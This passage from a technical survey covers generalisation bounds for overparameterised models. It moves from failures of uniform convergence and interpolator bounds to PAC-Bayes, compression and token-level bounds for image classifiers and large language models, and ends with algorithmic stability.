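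Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. If the labels are pure noise, flipping the sign of the junk features gives an equally likely sample, and the model trained on that sample predicts −y wherever the original label is y. Its squared error on each original example is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its test loss is σ². Any two-sided bound is therefore at least 3σ², although the gap between the trained model's training and test loss is only σ². For the class of all weight vectors whose norm is at most that of the minimum-norm interpolator, the largest gap grows without limit.

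With the restriction to interpolators, the worst test loss among weight vectors of length at most B is about

B² E‖x‖² / n.

With n = 10,000, σ² = 1, λ = 100 and one useful feature with variance 1 and weight 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared length of about 101. E‖x‖² is also 101, so the formula gives 1.02, close to the best possible loss of 1. This match requires the constant in front to be exactly 1. The bound of Srebro and colleagues for smooth losses has the same form when the training loss is zero, but even a factor of 2 would give 2.04, twice the loss to be explained.

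Zhou and colleagues proved the result for junk features and speculated that it might hold more widely. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved it for all linear regression problems with Gaussian inputs, and for any compact set of weight vectors, meaning one that is closed and bounded. They state the bound in terms of Gaussian width, the average size of the largest prediction that any member of the set makes on a random input. For Gaussian inputs, a sum of n inputs with random signs has the same distribution as √n times one input, so the Gaussian width divided by √n is the Rademacher complexity R of the predictions (defined with an absolute value). In its simplest form, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in the set satisfies

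L(w) ≤ (1 + β) [ R + r √( 2 ln(32/δ) / n ) ]².

Here r is the largest standard deviation of any member's predictions plus the standard deviation of the true signal. It replaces M, which is infinite for squared error with Gaussian data. The correction β is at most 66 √( ln(1/δ) / n ), and the theorem applies only if β is at most 1. With the constant at 66 and δ = 0.05, meeting that condition requires about 13,000 examples, and reducing β to 0.1 requires about 1.3 million.

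A few input directions with a large variance, like the useful feature above, can make r too large. The full theorem lets us treat them separately. This adds a term to β, which is small if there are far fewer such directions than examples. For the minimum-norm interpolator to approach the best possible loss, the remaining directions must far outnumber the examples, their variance must not be concentrated in a few of them, and the true signal in them must be weak.

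The bound also explains why interpolators with nearly minimal norm do well. In the limit, those with a norm up to 10% above the minimum have a test loss at most 21% above σ². Low norm and zero training loss are enough together, but Zhou and colleagues show that neither is enough alone. Uniform convergence therefore succeeds here even though the labels are noisy. However, the proof depends on Gaussian inputs, and the theorem assumes squared error and labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar bound should not hold for non-Gaussian inputs, but they leave the question open. No one has derived an equally sharp result for the deep networks whose norms grew with n in the previous section.

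### What a bound must depend on

Other impossibility results apply to bounds that use only certain information, whether or not their proofs use uniform convergence. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, study the minimum-norm interpolator's excess loss, which is its test loss minus the lowest achievable loss. They consider bounds that depend only on the trained model, the sample size n and δ, and that meet a mild condition on how they change with n. Any such bound that is valid for all the distributions they consider must sometimes stay above a constant while the excess loss goes to zero.

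The general reason is that different distributions can lead to the same model at the same sample size. The bound then has the same value for all of these distributions, so it must be large enough for the worst of them.

This result rules out formulas such as a norm divided by √n as tight bounds on the excess loss. Koehler and colleagues explain that it doesn't rule out their interpolator bound. The excluded bounds cannot use the training loss or the noise level σ², whereas the interpolator bound requires a training loss of zero. The interpolator bound also applies to the whole test loss, so bounding the excess requires knowing σ² and subtracting it.

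*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) extends the question to bounds that may use the entire training set as well as the trained model. It shows that, for overparameterised models, no such bound can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test loss for every distribution and every algorithm.

A simplified version of the argument starts with a million equally likely inputs, 1,000 training examples and a class that can produce any labelling. First suppose that a coin toss set the label of each input. A model that fits the sample then has an error of about 50% on new examples. Now suppose that the true labels are the ones the model predicts. The same sample could have led an algorithm to the same model, but the test error is now zero. A bound computed from the sample and the model has the same value in both cases. It must be at least about 50% to be valid in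 the first case, so it is far too high in the second.

A generalisation bound that also depends on the training algorithm cannot be uniformly tight for an algorithm that predicts well on certain distributions.

A bound can still be tight for photographs and loose for coin tosses, but only if it assumes something about the data that the sample alone can't confirm, much as a sample with no large losses couldn't confirm that large losses were rare. Unlabelled data can supply some of the missing information. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports that how often two separately trained networks disagree on unlabelled images closely tracks their test error. This helps to estimate the error but doesn't explain why it is low.

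### Explanations that avoid the worst case

Several papers from 2026 start from the premise that worst-case bounds over a class fail, and study typical models or the path that training takes. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D (now the number of layers) whose weights are drawn at random from all settings that fit the training data. It assumes that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function.

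Many parameter settings make the large network imitate the small one. Let p be the share of the parameter space they occupy. A setting with an error rate of t fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). Settings with an error well above ln(1/p)/n therefore rarely fit all n examples in large enough numbers to outweigh those that imitate the small network. Madhow and Wang show that ln(1/p) is at most of order wdWD, up to logarithms, so the error is at most of order wdWD/n. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 150,000/n, ignoring constants, for a network with about 9 million weights.

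This argument allows for interpolators that generalise very badly, as long as they are rare, so it doesn't conflict with Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. It is close to the function-based PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section, which also depends on how often random weights fit the data. But it describes an algorithm that nobody can run, and SGD may favour different solutions. Label noise also weakens it. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order Wη, which for W = 1,000 is informative only when fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

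Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track a network's outputs during training and divide the possible changes to the training outputs into directions in which training reduced the loss and a "reservoir" of directions in which it did not. Errors in the reservoir cannot affect test predictions, because the same derivatives of the training outputs determine how the weights move and how the test predictions respond. This explains why unfitted noise does no harm, but it does not cover fitted noise, because a model that matches every training output exactly has no error left in the reservoir. For fitted noise, Litman and Guo argue that the random fluctuations of SGD largely cancel while the true signal accumulates. That argument requires the gradients to change little when individual training examples change, so it relies partly on algorithmic stability, which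 is another approach.

An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the trained model. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. Katende's *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) tracks how the effect of replacing one example grows during training. If each step multiplies the existing difference between the two models by at most a and adds at most b, the difference after T steps is at most b(1 + a + … + a^(T−1)). With b = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.001 for a = 0.99 but 21 for a = 1.01. Katende also sketches a proof that this kind of stability fails for some interpolators with a low test loss, because it is measured at the worst possible input and replacing one example can greatly change the predictions on a few unlikely inputs.

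In the linear example, stability holds on average but fails in the worst case. Removing one training example and retraining raises the margin on the noise-reversed version of that example from about −28 to 4. The loss there changes from 1 to 0, so worst-case stability fails as badly as uniform convergence. On the removed example itself, the margin falls from about 36 to 4, and the prediction remains correct with probability 99.997%. The retrained classifier has never seen this example, so its probability of getting it wrong equals the expected test error of a classifier trained on n − 1 examples.

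## Bounds that give informative numbers for deep models, and how they handle the range

The Rademacher bound adds the same complexity term for every model in the class, so even a simple model is penalised for the richness of the whole class. The bounds that give informative numbers for deep networks let this term differ from model to model. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a prior, which gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The larger a model's weight, the smaller its complexity term and the tighter its bound.

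### From a maximum to a prior

The proof is the union bound from the coin-tosser example, but with unequal shares of δ. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with P(h)δ as its failure probability. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + M √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If N models have equal weights of 1/N, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln N and we are back to the direct union bound.

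M now multiplies the whole added term, so doubling the range doubles both the penalty for choosing a model and the allowance for an unlucky sample.

The most useful prior for deep networks favours models that fit into small files. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use weights that roughly halve with each extra bit. If a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct h, then

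ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C,

where the last term pays for marking where the file ends. With 50,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.24 for a file of one kilobyte and reaches 1 at about 18 kilobytes. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 4,000 kilobytes, so it needs drastic compression before the bound is useful.

No choice of prior makes the bound informative for the classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. This classifier has a test error near zero but mislabels every point in the equally likely sample S′. With ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), the bound also limits how far the error on a sample can exceed the test error, so if it holds on S′, its added term for that classifier must be close to 1. For models of this kind, an informative number has to come from a related model, such as a compressed or randomised version.

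### Randomised models

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") cover models with random weights. After training, the engineer chooses a distribution Q over models and draws a fresh model from it for each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q, replaces ln(1/P(h)). Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard theorem with an explicit range. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

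average test loss ≤ average training loss + M √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q.

If Q contains a single model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) again. Spreading Q over many good models makes it smaller. If a million models fit the data equally well and each has a prior weight of 10⁻¹⁰, the divergence is 23.0 when Q contains one of them and 9.2 when Q is uniform over all of them. The bound is therefore smaller for networks whose weights can change a good deal without affecting the training loss.

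Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to compute the first informative numbers for trained networks with far more weights than examples. They hypothesised that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearby solutions is almost as good. They started from the weights SGD found and let Q be a normal distribution with a separate variance for each weight. They adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound. The prior was a normal distribution with a centre fixed in advance. They chose its variance from a list and divided δ among the entries.

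On a two-class version of MNIST, the bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22% across several architectures, compared with about 3% for a bound from held-out data. The Rademacher bounds that Dziugaite and Roy evaluated on trained ReLU networks were all vacuous.

They used a sharper version of the theorem for error rates. It bounds the divergence between the training error q and the test error p,

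q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

If the training error is zero and the right-hand side is 0.02, the test error is at most 2%. The square-root version would give about 10%.

### Compressing image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the file-size idea to networks of practical size. Its error bound for ImageNet was 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The paper calls its bounds far from tight and says a sharp one would require a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy that fits into 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size the paper achieved. With 1.28 million training examples, the formula above would bound that network's test error by 10% + 26% = 36%, compared with a true error of 30%.

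In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues found a better way to shrink the file. They write the weights as θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short vector. Training changes only w, and a random seed reproduces θ₀ and A, so the file only has to store w. They round the entries of w to a few learned levels and give common levels shorter codes. With 1,000 entries, seven levels and an average of 2 bits per entry, the file takes about 2,200 bits, and the added term for 50,000 examples is 0.12.

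The table shows their bounds on the test error.

| Dataset | Error of guessing | Prior fixed without data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, they trained a first model on part of the data, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound on the rest. The bound is valid because the prior is independent of the examples used to compute it, but it explains little about why learning works. Lotfi and colleagues show this by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the first model alone, with the remaining data as a held-out test. These bounds matched or beat earlier ones with data-dependent priors. They conclude that the looser bounds in the third column are better evidence about generalisation.

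### Making the log loss bounded

For error rates M is 1, so everything depends on the size of the file. Language models add a second difficulty. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Here it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this by prediction smoothing. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, they replace p with

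(1 − α)p + α/V.

This mixes the model's prediction with a uniform guess. The new probability is at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). The new probability is also at most 1 − α + α/V, which gives a lower limit on the loss. Subtracting the two limits gives the range:

M = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α ).

The average loss over a document lies in the same interval. For V = 50,000, M is 18.8 bits when α = 0.1 and 25.6 bits when α = 0.001.

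A larger α makes good predictions slightly worse. The smoothed probability is at least (1 − α)p, so the training loss rises by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)). If r is the square root in the bound, the added term is Mr. The table gives the sum of the maximum rise in training loss and Mr, in bits per token.

| α | M | Largest rise in training loss | Total for r = 0.1 | Total for r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
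| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.152 | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 0.001 | 2.56 | 0.26 |

The larger the file is relative to the data, the more smoothing helps. Setting the derivative of the total to zero shows that the best α is almost exactly r. However, smoothing cannot make the range small. At α = 0.5, M is still 15.6 bits, the loss of a uniform guess, and reducing it to 9 bits would require α = 0.99.

The engineer may choose α after training, provided that the file records the choice. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values, which takes 3 bits.

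### Bounds for whole documents

The tokens in a text depend on one another, so this first bound treats each document as one example. To make the file small enough, Lotfi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 in a restricted form they call SubLoRA. SubLoRA limits the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices and generates the entries of those matrices from a much shorter vector.

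The resulting bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Models with up to 849 million weights have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10. The bound is 70.76 bits for the ordinary GPT-2 model, compressed only by rounding its weights after training.

M also affects how much the bound increases when the training loss is estimated from a sample. To save computation, Lotfi and colleagues measured the loss on 10,000 random documents instead of the whole training set. With M = 18.8 and δ = 0.05, this adds about 0.23 bits to the bound, while for an error rate it would add only 0.012.

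The compressed model has a validation loss of 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model. The guarantee is only 1.6 bits above the compressed model's loss, but compression raised that loss by 6.2 bits. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

### Counting tokens

OpenWebText, the training set in these experiments, has about 9 billion tokens but far fewer documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses each token as an example. The difference between a token's expected loss given the preceding text and its actual loss averages zero whatever that text was, so these differences form a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality bounds the sum of such a sequence much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms.

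The bound has the same form as before, except that n is the number of tokens and M is the root mean square of the ranges at each token. This allows α to differ between tokens. Lotfi and colleagues add a network output that sets α from the context, which noticeably lowers the bound.

With so many examples, the file can be much larger. They computed bounds on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, for published LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits and no special training.

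| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on the error of the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst bound because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, r is about 0.20 for 70 billion weights and 0.064 for 7 billion. With α = 0.1 and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, M is 18.1, so the added term would be about 3.6 bits for the 70-billion-weight model and 1.2 bits for the 7-billion-weight model.

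These models write good text, and their bounds reflect more than word frequencies. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 with rounded weights has a bound of 7.6 bits, compared with 10.5 bits for the best bound on a Markov chain, which predicts from the last few tokens by counting.

The token-level bound, though, limits only the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the training data. This is narrower than test loss because it excludes new contexts. When a context fully determines the next token, the redrawn token is the same as the original, so a model can do well by memorising it. Memorising is not enough when several continuations are possible, and Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even for a fixed context. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

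### Reducing the role of the range

Azuma's inequality uses the full range at every token, even if the loss rarely comes near its upper limit. This matters when models and datasets grow together. For a fixed computing budget, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per weight. At b bits per weight, the cost of the model per token is then

c = b ln 2 / 20,

ignoring a negligible term for δ. Since c does not depend on the size of the model, the added term M√(c/2) does not shrink as models grow.

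Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replace it with

Mc + v√c,

where v measures how much the loss varies from token to token. It is at most twice the root-mean-square difference between the actual loss and the loss that the model itself predicts for that token. This is the counterpart, for dependent data, of the empirical Bernstein bound described earlier. M now multiplies c instead of √c, which helps because c is well below 1.

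They work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, which makes c about 1/9. The loss is now in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Source of the added term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| c ln V, from the range | 1.2 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

With Azuma's inequality and the best α, the total would be about 3.2 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats and uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8, so the new bound is informative, but it still allows the test loss to be almost twice the training loss. Finzi and colleagues suspect that the smoothing term is too large, and in this example it is. The best α is c/(1 + c), or 0.1, and calculating the effect of smoothing directly gives 0.36 instead of 0.47.

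The claim in the title rests on two arguments, and the stronger one is not fully a proof. Finzi and colleagues first evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, with weights rounded to 4 bits. As the models grew, the variation in the loss and the cost of rounding both fell, but the two largest terms, which come from the loss range and from smoothing, stayed constant. To show that these terms shrink too, they argue that a model's information content grows more slowly than its number of weights. They estimate this content from the area between the training curve and the final loss, and find that it grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights. However, one step of the estimate is an approximation rather than a strict inequality, and the scaling comes from measured training curves, whose shape they acknowledge they have not explained.

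*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by how many sparse features a model uses, rather than how many weights it has. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, which is about twice the measured loss of 7.37 and just below the 15.62 that guessing would give. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous.

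### Checking answers instead of probabilities

A different loss can avoid the range problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study language models trained on questions whose answers a program can check. They bound the share of correct answers, so M is 1 and the predictions need no smoothing. For database queries, training used rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but the bound on accuracy still has M = 1 because it does not depend on what training optimised.

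The model samples its answers, which adds a second source of randomness. Zhu and colleagues generate the random numbers separately from the model, so each answer is a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model. They apply the prior-weighted bound to the change that training made to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. To keep this change small, they first train a teacher model without restrictions, then use it to train a student model with only a few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels.

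On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of conventionally trained models. For mathematics, with 456,285 questions, the added generalisation term implies a file of about one kilobyte.

The guarantee takes the base model as given, so it explains only what the last stage of training added. It also requires the base model to be independent of the training questions, but these come from public datasets that the base model may have been trained on. A held-out test of 4,096 questions would give a much tighter guarantee, within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and would also cover the teacher.

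### Tight numbers as explanations

Most of these bounds apply to a compressed, smoothed or randomised model rather than the original network, whose performance we want to explain. Bazinet and colleagues use unlabelled data to extend such bounds to the original network. If the original network makes a mistake, either the simpler model also makes a mistake or the two disagree. The original's test error is therefore at most the simpler model's test error plus the rate of disagreement, which can be estimated without labels.

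For a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, this gives a bound of 28% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 35% with a compressed one. A norm-based bound for the same network is about 4 × 10²¹%. But both surrogates started from a network trained on at least half of the training data, so they share the weakness of data-dependent priors. The best bound, 17%, came from training a network on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest. This is a held-out test of a similar network, so it doesn't explain why either network generalises.

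Zhang and Louis object even to compression bounds with a fixed prior. When they recomputed the 2022 image bounds for training sets of different sizes, the compressed network had a large training error, which grew with training set size and stayed close to its test error. The original networks usually have a training error near zero, so most of the bound came from errors that compression introduced rather than from the complexity term. The KL term also hardly changed with training set size or between MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it did not reflect that CIFAR-10 is harder to learn.

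The first objection is convincing, and the language models show the same effect, with compression adding 6.2 bits to the loss and the guarantee adding only 1.6. The second is weaker because Zhang and Louis appear to have held the length of w fixed while they varied the data, and that length largely determines the size of the file. In the original method, the length is chosen to give the best bound for each dataset, so a harder dataset can lead to a larger file.

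Some evidence also links compressibility to what makes learning possible. In the 2022 experiments, shuffling the pixels of each image made the bounds worse, and starting from a network trained on other images made them better. For language models, shuffling the tokens within each sequence also made the bounds worse. A bound that depended only on the architecture would have stayed the same. The experiments support the idea that networks generalise when the data have a structure that a short description can capture, but they don't show why ordinary training, which does not optimise for compressed size, produces networks that compress well.

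### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds need neither a prior nor a maximum over a class. Suppose that replacing one training example never changes the trained model's loss on any example by more than β. The generalisation gap is then at most β on average over samples. For a high-probability version, note that replacing one example changes the test loss by at most β and the training loss by at most β + M/n, because the replaced example itself can contribute a change of M/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

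L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + β + (2nβ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where h is the trained model. M enters exactly as it does in the concentration term of the Rademacher bound, and it doesn't multiply any measure of complexity. With 50,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/n, the added terms total 0.016. The difficulty is in proving that β is this small. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example it is 1, which makes the bound vacuous.
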